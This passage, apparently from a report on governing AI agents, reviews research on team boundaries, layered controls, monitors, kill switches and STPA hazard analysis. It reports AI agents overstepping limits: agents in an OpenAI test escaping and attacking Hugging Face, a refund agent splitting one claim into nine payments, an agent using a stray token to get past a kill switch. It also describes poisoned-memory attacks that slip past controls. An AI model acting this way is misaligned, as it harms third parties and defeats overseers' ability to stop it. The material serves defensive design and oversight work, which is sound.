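One way around this problem is to list all the connections in a project, including those that caused no trouble, and see which ones people handled. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, did this for an aircraft engine that Pratt & Whitney developed from an earlier model. The engine had 54 components, each with its own design team. Design experts identified 569 interfaces where one component depended on another, for instance by receiving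 heat or force from it. The researchers then surveyed the teams about their technical discussions.

In 220 cases, or 39 percent, a team had not directly sought information from the team that designed a component its own depended on. The company had organized the teams into eight groups, one for each major engine system. For interfaces between groups, the share without direct discussion was 52 percent. The researchers considered even this result better than expected, because teams talked so little outside their own groups.

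In the study, teams were more likely to discuss strong interfaces than weak ones, but they still did not directly discuss 28 percent of the strong ones, compared with 47 percent of the weak ones. Sosa and colleagues expected an interface's importance to be especially helpful in getting teams to communicate across group boundaries, but did not find this. In interviews, engineers confirmed that teams had mistaken many strong interfaces between groups for weak ones. A team that underestimates an interface has little reason to contact the other team.

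Most of the missed connections did little harm. Missing a weak one typically reduced performance or durability slightly, and the project set new industry standards for speed and cost. But two major setbacks came from strong interfaces that teams in different groups had missed. One damaged hardware in early tests, and a redesign followed. The other shortened the life of a critical component, which the company discovered only when the first engines entered service and the problem was much more expensive to correct.

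The company had tried to prevent such problems with a shared requirements document that teams updated regularly. Because of this document, one turbine team met with a fan team about a test that would send high loads through the engine. In two other cases, teams followed the written requirements and saw no need to meet, so they missed loads that were not in the document. Those two cases nearly fit the definition of a seam failure, because each team satisfied its own specification.

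The 39 percent figure probably overstates neglect, because teams could learn what they needed through a third team and the researchers left out six integration teams that talked to almost everyone. The study also covers only one engine. The teams were grouped by engine system, so every boundary between groups was also a boundary between technical systems, and the data do not show which of the two discouraged discussion.

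### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

Software companies keep detailed records of who changed what, so researchers can compare thousands of components. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili examined 3,404 Windows Vista binaries (compiled program files), comprising more than 50 million lines of code, to test whether the organization behind each binary could predict its failures in the six months after release.

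They used eight measures. Three counted the engineers who had edited the binary, how many of them had since left the company, and the edits themselves. The other five measured how concentrated the work was. For instance, one identified the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits, and another counted the organizations that had each made more than a tenth of them. A binary with edits from several organizations and no clear owner would score badly.

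The researchers fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. On average, 87 percent of the binaries that the model flagged were in fact failure-prone, a measure called precision. The model found 84 percent of all the failure-prone binaries, a measure called recall. Nagappan and colleagues also compared it with models based on more familiar measures:

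| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

This is strong evidence that organizational data help to locate failures, but weaker evidence that organizational boundaries cause them. A component's difficulty may cause it both to attract many engineers from many teams and to fail more often. The number of edits appears in both the organizational model and the code-change model, so comparing the two does not fully separate organizational factors from code changes. The accuracy figures are for all eight measures together, so they do not show how much the number of organizations contributed.

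### Who needs to coordinate and who does

Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, a 2013 study, came closer to measuring seams. They compared the developers who needed to coordinate with those who had a way to do so. If one developer changed a file that had often changed together with another developer's file, the two needed to coordinate. The researchers called the match between need and opportunity congruence:

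congruence = pairs who need to coordinate and have a channel ÷ all pairs who need to coordinate

If ten pairs of developers need to coordinate and six of those pairs have a channel, congruence is 0.6. One version of the measure counted a pair as having a channel if they were on the same team, and another if they worked at the same site. Neither shows whether the developers talked. For one project, the researchers could also count conversations in chat rooms and comments on shared tasks.

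That project was a data storage system with 114 developers in eight teams. The other was automotive software with 380 developers in 37 teams across Europe and India. In both, files were less likely to need a defect fix when more of the developers who needed to coordinate were on the same team. Moving from the lowest to the highest observed team congruence lowered a file's estimated probability of failure by 18.6 percent in the storage project and 7.6 percent in the automotive project. Developers also tended to finish tasks faster when congruence was higher.

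The researchers controlled for file size, the amount of change and the number of technical dependencies, so complicated code alone does not explain the result. It is still a correlation, and the data omitted telephone calls and email. For the automotive project, "failures" meant defects found in late testing, because defects after release were rare. *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2010), a related study of cars, measured quality by warranty repairs. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite it as evidence that mismatches between needed and actual coordination also harm car quality.

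Coordination needs also changed from month to month. The average developer in the automotive project had about 26 in a month, about five of them new. Many of the new ones involved people on other teams, some of whom the developer had not needed to coordinate with for at least three months. In both projects, the match between teams and the work they shared declined over time. So a company that assigns responsibilities well at the start can still develop seams later, as Knight and Microsoft did when they changed old systems.

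### The CASE study of agent failures

The largest of these samples for AI agents is in *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026). The researchers collected 62 documented failures from 2023 to July 2026, mostly from a public incident database, companies' own reports and security researchers' disclosures. They found that 51 (82 percent) involved more than one layer.

Their layers are not the identity, policy, orchestration and logging layers. They divide controls by the scale at which a problem arises:

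- control of an individual agent, such as limits on its tools and spending;
- interactions among agents, such as errors that spread through shared memory;
- human oversight, such as approvals and the means to override an agent;
- operation of many agents, such as deployment, monitoring and rollback.

This scheme can split one team's work between layers or combine the work of several teams in one layer. For example, limits on a credential belong to the first layer and a unique identity for each agent belongs to the fourth, but one identity team could own both. An incident can therefore involve several CASE layers but only one team.

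The coding rule also affects the results. Each incident's primary layer is the earliest one that could have interrupted the failure if it had worked correctly. Any other layers that contributed are secondary. Under this rule, 52 of the 62 incidents have individual-agent control as their primary layer. Of those, 36 also involved human oversight and 43 involved operations.

Telukunta and colleagues emphasize the secondary layers and argue that protecting only the individual agent leaves much of the problem unaddressed. But judging by the primary codes, better control of a single agent could have interrupted most of these failures. The researchers had predicted that interaction and oversight would account for a larger share of the primary codes, and they acknowledge that the data did not support this.

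AI models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.8 read each source twice, with differently worded instructions, and picked out features of the incident. Fixed rules then mapped those features to layers, and the study's first author settled disagreements. As a check, a GPT-5.6 model from OpenAI repeated the work. The two models agreed fairly well on the primary codes, scoring 0.643 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether a system counted as an agent.

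Agreement on the secondary layers was much worse. The average overlap between the two models' lists was 0.173, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means nothing in common. The 82 percent figure depends on these secondary codes, so the low overlap makes the exact percentage and the breakdown by layer hard to trust. It does not refute the finding, because two coders can disagree about which extra layers were involved and still agree that there was at least one.

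The study also lacks a comparison with agents that caused no harm. Its authors separately scored 35 publicly described deployments and found no evidence in any of them of controls on interactions among agents. They counted missing evidence as a missing control, so the deployments may have more controls than the scores show. But if nearly every deployment has gaps in several layers, nearly every failure will occur in a deployment with such gaps, whatever caused it. A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that these gaps are common. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84 percent claimed to see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes.

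### Testing control layers in combination

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by sending the same requests through different sets of controls. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 555 were legitimate requests that the system should permit. The rest were harmless in intent but broke an access rule. The researchers tested six combinations of controls:

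| Controls in place | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules for each role | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| Basic rules and a ban on reaching other customers' data | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| External policy checks with a risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy checks and signed credentials | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy checks and proof that the program running the action is unaltered | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
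| All of these | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

Most of the improvement over the basic rules came from one simple addition, the ban on accessing other customers' data. The fuller policy checks stopped 25 more attacks but refused 26 legitimate requests. Each of the last two checks stopped the same eight further attacks, so one of them looks redundant.

The credential check looked redundant only because the researchers had generated data in which every attack with a bad credential also came from an altered program, so either check could catch it. They then let the two problems occur separately across ten sets of requests. Of the 92 attacks that passed the policy checks, the credential check caught 61, the program check caught 58, and together they caught all 92. Two layers can therefore seem to duplicate each other when the test data has no attacks that get past only one of them.

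About a quarter of the attacks succeeded under every combination. The most successful used poisoned memory, meaning false information planted where an agent would later rely on it. These attacks led to requests for permitted tools and data, so the rules did not block them. The retailer's nine refunds passed for a similar reason.

The percentages are weak evidence about real attacks. Ali and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defenses, and built most types of attack with features that a particular control could detect. No AI model took part. They also replayed recorded actions from AgentDojo, a public test of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, against a simpler set of rules, which blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals (88.9 percent) and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. This result is more convincing because other people designed the attacks, but it does not show what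 a live agent would do after a refusal.

### Team boundaries and technical layers

The best evidence about team boundaries comes from Cataldo and Herbsleb, because they allowed for technical dependencies and still found fewer failures where teams matched the work. The average effect was modest. In the engine project, most missed connections cost little but a few were very expensive, which suggests how a modest average can be consistent with the disasters in the six cases. But both studies examined people building a product, not people controlling a system that acts while they watch.

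The two agent studies are closer to the subject but did not measure ownership. Telukunta and colleagues coded what went wrong but not which team was responsible. In the experiment, one group of researchers built every layer, and the policy checks always received the correct role and customer for each request. A real policy team depends on an identity team for those facts. Because the experiment was designed with layers that fitted together, it could not produce a seam failure.

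Counting technical layers can also miss a seam. At Microsoft, both sides of the missed token check were in the identity layer, but different teams owned them. Conversely, one team can own several layers and share all its information across them. Telukunta and colleagues have released their coded incidents, so other researchers could record who owned each control and test whether failures that crossed team boundaries lasted longer or did more damage.

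## Dividing ownership and authority inside one organization

Companies that run AI agents have to decide who owns each control before such research exists. Within one organization, senior managers can reassign duties and overrule either side of a dispute. The decision is still difficult because giving controls separate owners makes them less likely to share a mistake but creates more seams.

### Three ways to divide ownership

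A company can make one person accountable for the whole control system. It can build a shared platform where product teams run their agents. Or it can leave each control with a separate team and connect the controls through written agreements.

| | One accountable owner | Shared platform | Separate owners with agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The owner | The platform team sets minimum rules, and product teams add their own | Each team, for its own layer |
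| Who sees the logs | The owner's staff see all of them | The platform team sees all of them, and product teams see their own agents' logs | Each team sees its own, plus whatever the agreements provide |
| Who can stop an agent | The owner and anyone the owner authorizes | The platform team, and product teams if the platform lets them | Each team can block only its own layer |
| How it fails | One mistaken assumption shapes every layer | One platform fault reaches every agent | Warnings and assumptions get lost between teams |

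At the retailer whose agent split an $1,800 claim into nine refunds, a single owner could have ordered the platform team to send the claim's total to the policy engine. But a single owner can still fail to connect controls. Knight Capital had exclusive control of its router and its risk limits and never linked them. A single owner also has no outsider to question a bad assumption. If the owner believes that a limit on each transaction covers whole claims, the rule, the software and the alerts may all reflect that belief.

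A shared platform suits companies with many agents. AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* describes a version in which a central council sets security baselines, keeps a register of agents, issues their identities and runs shared monitoring. Each business unit writes rules specific to its agents, watches them and is the first to respond to its own incidents. The council must review an agent that can change data outside its unit, or whose failure could affect another unit or an outsider. The retailer's refund agent would fall into the most closely supervised tier because it deals with customers. AWS lists the kill switch, which halts agents immediately, only among the council's duties, so a company that copies this plan would still have to decide how a business unit stops its own agent.

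The platform's typical weakness is a fault that every agent inherits. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) cite a compromised entry in the tool catalog and a credential template that allows too much. Such a fault could spread widely at the American bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform. Assessing each agent separately might miss it. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to guarantee a ceiling on what any agent can do, and to test that guarantee. If the ceiling fails, every agent that relies on it loses its assurance.

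Many companies start with separate owners because their identity, compliance and security teams existed before their agents did. Each team knows its subject and can refuse a change that another team wants. But written agreements between teams cover only the needs that someone foresaw, as the aircraft-engine teams found when their shared requirements left out some loads. They also go out of date as the teams' work changes.

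### How much independence is worth

Companies use several layers because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues, no single safety technique is dependable enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation of the benefit: multiply the layers' miss rates together, provided that the layers fail independently. Four layers that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions would together miss 1 in 10,000:

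0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a common cause disables all four layers 1 percent of the time. They might all depend on the same identity service, for example, or an agent might obtain an administrator's credential. The combined miss rate rises to about 1 in 100:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101

The common cause now accounts for almost all the misses, so improving the individual layers would hardly help. If each layer missed 5 percent instead of 10, the total would fall only from 1.01 to 1.00 percent. Halving the misses from the common cause would reduce the total to 0.51 percent.

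Real controls can be partly independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which the controls should have blocked. One control was a set of 174 rules that searched each action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were AI judges, models that read the action and gave a verdict.

| Pair of controls | Missed separately | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
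|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate of one layer)

The average here is the geometric mean. The two Claude models were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, while the rules combined with one model were equivalent to about 2.1. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same company.

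Pattern-matching rules are not always a good control. They missed 53 percent of a set of examples from areas they did not target, such as cloud security. Nobody in the experiment adapted attacks to evade the controls. Yang found no sign that the rules and judges failed together, but could not establish that they failed independently.

### When extra safeguards add risk

Redundancy can also make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were calling for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) explains why more guards might produce less security:

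- **Common-mode error.** An extra guard may be an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being one, ten guards have almost a 10 percent chance of including at least one.
- **Social shirking.** Each guard may relax in the belief that others are watching.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

The earlier cases had similar problems. OpenAI's security tool gave the agents more credentials to steal, and the retailer's platform team and Challenger's managers each relied too heavily on a second safeguard.

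The designer Don Norman agreed with Sagan. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), he wrote that many attempts to improve safety and security weaken the systems they are meant to protect. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often real guards shirk or collude.

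Yang's measurements are a better guide to agent controls. Adding the rules to one Claude model clearly helped, and adding a second Claude model helped much less. Sagan's argument doesn't rule out extra controls, but anyone who proposes one should show what it catches that the others miss and what new access it needs.

### Whether independence requires separate owners

Engineering standards often use organizational separation as a substitute for measured independence. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and other systems, describes independent checkers as technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) objects that two organizations can meet this standard and still share blind spots because they use the same AI model. Separate human teams make the same mistakes too. In an experiment Ghanem recounts, the computer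 scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written programs, which failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Ghanem therefore treats independence as something to measure for each pair of controls. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is how much more often the two controls fail together than they would if their failures were independent. For Yang's two Claude models, it was about 4 percentage points. A company can measure it without knowing who owns either control.

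One organization can also build technically independent controls. ATLAS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, has a safety system separate from the software that runs the detector day to day. This system can override normal operation and put equipment into a safe state by itself (Sakharov, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, 2026). A retailer could similarly enforce payment limits on a separate server with its own credentials.

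Controls can fail together because they share a manager, budget or deadline, and giving them separate owners protects against this. Even two technically unrelated controls will both fail if a manager in a hurry to launch switches them off. NASA's booster safety staff, for example, had the same director as the engineers who developed the hardware.

Separation therefore matters most for the people who review the controls and can stop the agent, and less for the controls that check each action, which gain more from using different methods. A sensible compromise is to give the working controls one owner and give an outside reviewer direct access to the logs and authority to stop agents. This leaves a seam between the owner and the reviewer, but the company knows where it is. Reviewers should judge a case before seeing an AI model's verdict, since Ghanem warns that seeing it first makes a person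 more likely to repeat the model's mistake.

### Tools for managing seams

Each seam needs a named owner who can require changes on both sides or take a dispute to someone who can. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examined leading AI developers' published safety frameworks and related sources. These documents described four controls on internal coding agents, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but did not identify who writes the policy that each control enforces. The companies may have assigned this job without disclosing it. If they haven't, staff could approve many small exceptions without anyone noticing their combined effect.

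The owner should also keep a list of the assumptions each side makes about the other, worded specifically enough for someone to dispute. The retailer's platform team might have accepted "our software handles refunds correctly" but objected to "one claim never produces more than one refund." Each entry should name the two teams, the harm if the assumption is false, and the changes that require a new check. A fixed annual review isn't enough, because a change on one side can make an assumption false at any time. Hsu and colleagues apply this principle to approvals, which can lapse when an agent gets a new model, more tools or broader credentials.

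A single task identifier lets teams connect their records. At the retailer, the claim number should appear on every job, policy decision, payment and log entry. The software must attach the number, because an agent that can choose its own number could split one claim into nine apparently unrelated tasks. The company also needs to trace the agent's identity. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that databases, policy engines and audit logs may record the same identity differently, so their system keeps a fixed mapping between the versions.

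Tests should send a realistic task through all the layers. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it conflicts with a user's medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. The calendar and the email tool both work correctly, so testing each separately would miss the leak. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of such a system and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks when there were no restrictions, and found none once the model enforced rules on where private data could go.

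Managers who test each control separately can also misjudge which improvements are worthwhile. An extra set of cloud-security rules reduced the misses of Yang's rule layer by 20 percent, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had let through.

Joint exercises test the people who respond to incidents. An exercise might give security staff an alert, hide the explanation in another team's records, and measure how long the teams take to connect the alert to its explanation and pause the agent. Practice matters more as agents improve, because staff will have fewer real incidents to learn from. Ghanem also recommends inserting known faults into reviewers' ordinary work to keep them alert.

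### Who can stop an agent

The person who sees a warning should be able to pause the agent without first finding its owner. Carlucci and colleagues found little public evidence that AI developers have arranged this for their internal agents. The published material named someone who could temporarily expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a trade-off in assigning the authority to abort an operation. If several operators each have that authority, one can act quickly, but each may assume that another will. A chain of command makes responsibility clearer but slows the response.

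A company can get much of the benefit of both local and central control by separating the right to stop an agent, the duty to decide what happens next and the power to restart it. Anyone who sees a warning on an agreed list may pause the agent. One on-call person must then decide within a fixed time what to do, as OpenAI now requires for its most severe alerts. Someone who did not order the original run must approve any restart. This partly resolves Perrow's dilemma, because the people closest to the problem can act immediately while central managers decide when work resumes.

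Staff will hesitate to use a stop that causes too much damage, so they need smaller options than disabling a shared account, such as pausing one claim or one agent. Managers should also make clear that they won't punish reasonable false alarms.

The stop must take effect quickly. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks its kill switch every time an agent asks for permission to act, so a stop applies to the next action instead of waiting for a credential to expire. But an agent that acts without asking can bypass such a switch, as the agent at PocketOS could have when it used a stray token to contact Railway directly.

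The mechanism should also run outside the AI model it controls, because an attacker who has compromised the model may have compromised every check that relies on it. Ghanem accepts that a simple automatic monitor could trigger the stop, as long as a person is responsible for its thresholds. When an agent can do damage in seconds, people have to set limits in advance. Ghanem would let agents act at full speed only where the company can reverse the action within an acceptable time. Other actions would wait for approval or be unavailable.

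### False alarms and slower work

These precautions can take a lot of staff time. Suppose agents perform 10,000 tasks a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful tasks and 2 percent of the others. Staff would receive nine real warnings and about 200 false ones each day. Spending 15 minutes on each warning would take more than 50 hours of work.

Adding layers catches more harmful actions but also causes more false alarms, because any single layer can stop an action. If four independent layers each wrongly stop 2 percent of harmless actions, together they stop almost 8 percent. People who are frequently asked for confirmation also learn to approve without reading. Doshi and colleagues suggest asking only about ambiguous or high-stakes actions, and using fixed rules to permit, require or block the rest.

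Referring a case to a person helps only if someone deals with it. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if those referrals counted as successes and 9.8 percent if they did not. The handoff of referred cases is a seam between the team that runs the judge and the team that staffs the review queue.

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their checks delay each request, and that an outage in the control service makes the system refuse legitimate work. AWS warns that business units respond to slow approvals by building unsanctioned agents.

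A company should therefore put the slowest controls on actions that are hard to reverse or affect outsiders. Mistakenly pausing a refund makes a customer wait, which is less serious than the data loss a mistaken deletion can cause.

### STPA and the nine refunds

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's model of accidents before an accident happens, looking for ways in which controls could together cause harm even if every part works. Leveson and Thomas, who have an interest in the method's success, report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and more, in all the comparisons they know of. There is also some evidence from industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at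 least four major incidents, though that judgment was made in hindsight.

The analysis takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, rather than doubts about its value, as the main limit on its use. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts would plausibly reach different results from the same sources. Applying STPA to the invented retailer takes four steps.

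**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** The retailer wants to avoid losing money on bad claims and losing customers whose valid claims go unpaid. A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to such a loss in bad conditions. There are two here:

- *Unreviewed payment:* the system pays a claim above $200 that no employee has reviewed.
- *Delay:* a valid claim waits too long.

Reversing the first hazard gives the safety requirement that the system must not pay any part of a claim over $200 until an employee has reviewed the claim. The existing limit on each transaction does not meet this requirement.

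**Step 2: map who controls what.** The analyst lists each controller, the actions it can take, and the information it needs and receives.

| Controller | Action | Information it needs | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Allow or refuse a refund, or refer it to a person | The size of the claim and whether someone has reviewed it | One refund's amount and the account name |
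| Orchestration software | Start, retry or end a job | Whether the claim is awaiting review | The status of each job |
| Security analyst | Report a concern | Which claim and agent produced each refund | Amounts and a shared account name |
| Identity team | Disable the account | A warning, and the agent responsible | Nothing until someone calls |

The map shows that the policy engine decides without the facts it needs, and that the analyst receives warnings but cannot act on them.

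**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** Leveson's accident model includes control actions that are missing, unsafe or badly timed. STPA adds actions that last too long or stop too soon. The retailer's analyst would check both the existing actions and a proposed power to pause payments for each of these problems.

| Problem | Approving a refund | Pausing payments on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | A valid claim goes unpaid (*delay*) | Payments continue after a warning (*unreviewed payment*) |
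| Done in the wrong situation | The engine approves part of an $1,800 claim that nobody has reviewed (*unreviewed payment*) | Staff pause a valid claim (*delay*) |
| Wrong time or order | Approval comes before the software has counted other claims on the same order (*unreviewed payment*) | The pause comes after the ninth refund (*unreviewed payment*) |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because approval is a single act | The pause ends before the review (*unreviewed payment*) or continues long after it (*delay*) |

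*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors in timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome, because AI can act much faster than people.

**Step 4 is to explain how each unsafe action could happen.** The engine might approve part of the large claim because compliance assumed that one claim would produce one refund, or because the request carries no claim number. A customer might divide one complaint into nine small claims on the same order. Even a correct decision to pause might fail, because refunds the engine has already approved could be waiting in the payment queue. This step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure to help beginners who get stuck and to reveal gaps.

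The retailer can now turn these explanations into changes and assign each one to an owner:

| Change | Owner |
|---|---|
| Require staff review whenever the claims on one order total more than $200 | Head of customer service |
| Take the order number, claim number and total claimed from the claims database, and attach them to every refund request and log entry so that the agent cannot edit them | AI platform team |
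| Base the policy rule on the total claimed, and refuse requests that lack these details | Compliance |
| Check for a pause immediately before each payment | AI platform team |
| Give each agent its own credential | Identity management |
| Let the on-call analyst pause one order or one agent | Security operations |
| Review referred claims within one working day, and approve any restart | Customer service |
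| Keep the list of shared assumptions, and repeat the full test whenever any of these teams changes its part | Head of the AI platform, as owner of the seam |

In the full test, the platform head submits an $1,800 claim as nine simultaneous refunds, then again as nine separate claims on one order. Both times, the system should pay nothing, the case should reach a reviewer, and the analyst should be able to view and pause all nine requests together. A valid $150 claim should still go through without delay.

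## Duties between organizations: contracts, standards and law

Every change in the retailer's plan has an owner who works for the retailer. If a vendor ran the agent and a payment processor issued the refunds, the head of the AI platform could ask the processor to check for a pause before each payment but could not require it. The full test would need consent from both the vendor and the processor. Nobody at any of the three companies could inspect, log or stop the whole process.

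### Three tiers of shared governance

Reid and colleagues name the three tiers in their study singular governance (one organization governs every agent), federated governance (several organizations follow rules that they negotiate or accept from a platform such as an online marketplace) and open environments (no shared rules apply). Each step takes away some controls:

| Tier | Controls an organization loses | Possible substitutes |
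|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | None in principle | None needed |
| Federated governance | Inspecting or stopping the other side's agents, keeping one log of the whole process, testing the whole system alone, reversing a completed deal | Shared identities, signed logs, joint tests, waiting periods before deals become final |
| Open environments | The same controls, plus the shared rules and any way to enforce them | Agents with narrow tasks and few tools, or standards that others adopt voluntarily |

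A hypothetical purchase in the study illustrates the second tier. A buyer authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, the buyer realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A manager could cancel the order if this happened within one company, but here the seller has a deal that looked valid, so the buyer must go through the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this on its own by making its agent check the limit again before committing. A waiting period would also have helped, but only the marketplace could provide it.

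Reid and colleagues treat moving to a higher tier as a choice an organization makes when it deploys an agent, but they warn that it can also happen unnoticed, for instance when a customer sends an agent to a service built for people. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a more extreme example, OpenAI's test began under singular governance and ended in an open environment because the agents got out. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test, so the two companies had no shared log, contact or stop procedure.

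The second tier can also apply to a single company, since the study counts a division or even a team as an "organization" if it has its own authority. By that definition, the retailer's four teams already work under federated governance, though they share a superior.

### Supplier contracts

A contract between companies can create some of the authority that a common superior would have. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants agree in advance on how their agents must be configured, who pays for harm, how to test the agents together and how to respond to an incident. They also want shared definitions, because two companies can use a term such as "deadline" or "authorized" in different senses. The retailer might take "paused" to mean that no money leaves the company, while the payment processor might take it to mean only that it should accept no new refunds.

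Contracts have three weaknesses here. They bind only the companies that sign them, so a retailer that rents an agent usually has no agreement with the developer of the underlying model. Small customers such as PocketOS have little bargaining power and generally have to accept their suppliers' standard terms. Finally, a liability clause provides for compensation after harm occurs, which may encourage a supplier to be careful but does not give anyone a way to stop a running agent.

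### Agent identities and shared logs

A stop order or a log entry is useful to another company only if that company can tell which agent it refers to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by South and colleagues, recommends that agents stop borrowing their users' credentials. Instead, a token should identify both the agent and the person it acts for. When one agent hands work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first had, and preferably less:

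permissions of the second agent ⊆ permissions of the first agent

If the retailer's agent may refund up to $200 on one claim, an agent it calls for help could not refund more than that or act on any other claim.

Reid and colleagues, who rely on this paper, consider the technology for tracing an agent to an accountable owner mature within a single organization but much less mature across organizations. Microsoft, AWS and Google could each implement identity standards differently, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for connecting the versions. DataRobot's *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains* similarly concludes that a token may mean nothing outside the system that issued it and that nobody has a clean solution. DataRobot sells software for managing agents, so it has some interest in stressing the difficulty, but the admission also covers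 its own products.

Standards bodies are trying to build on existing standards. Contributors from AWS, OpenAI and other companies have submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft combines current identity protocols instead of inventing a new one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and proposed a project on applying existing identity and authorization standards to agents. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

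Shared identities let organizations join their logs. Reid and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each organization signs its own agents' records with a cryptographic key, so that others can detect later changes. The signature shows that the organization vouched for the record but does not prove that the recorded action took place. Even a complete record may not identify a culprit, because some harms come from many individually reasonable actions by different agents. Organizations can assign responsibility for such harms only by agreeing on it beforehand.

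### Reporting incidents

Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harms that have already become public. Reid and colleagues point out that these databases miss the subtler failures that companies find internally and have little wish to publicize. Those failures are the most useful for finding seams early. Because a problem that begins in one organization can affect another, Reid and colleagues propose requiring participants in a shared system to report incidents to one another.

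The US government has begun to ask companies for reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, linked the first action of President Trump's AI task force to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. In October, the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification." One of its vice chairs is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

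A central system could reveal that several companies have the same problem, but a company can report only what its staff have recognized. OpenAI could not have told anyone in the week of July 13 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because it did not find out until July 20. It could have reported the forbidden internet access in May, but only if the team that saw it had known that it counted as an incident.

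### METR's proposal for independent investigations

The evaluator METR lists its proposal for outside investigations under July 28, 2026, on its *Updates* page, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion. Companies would log every case in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, as The Decoder summarizes the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

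Investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for causes, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address those causes. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests retraining without parts of the data to see whether the behavior changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so investigators could do a shorter one first and publish the basic facts.

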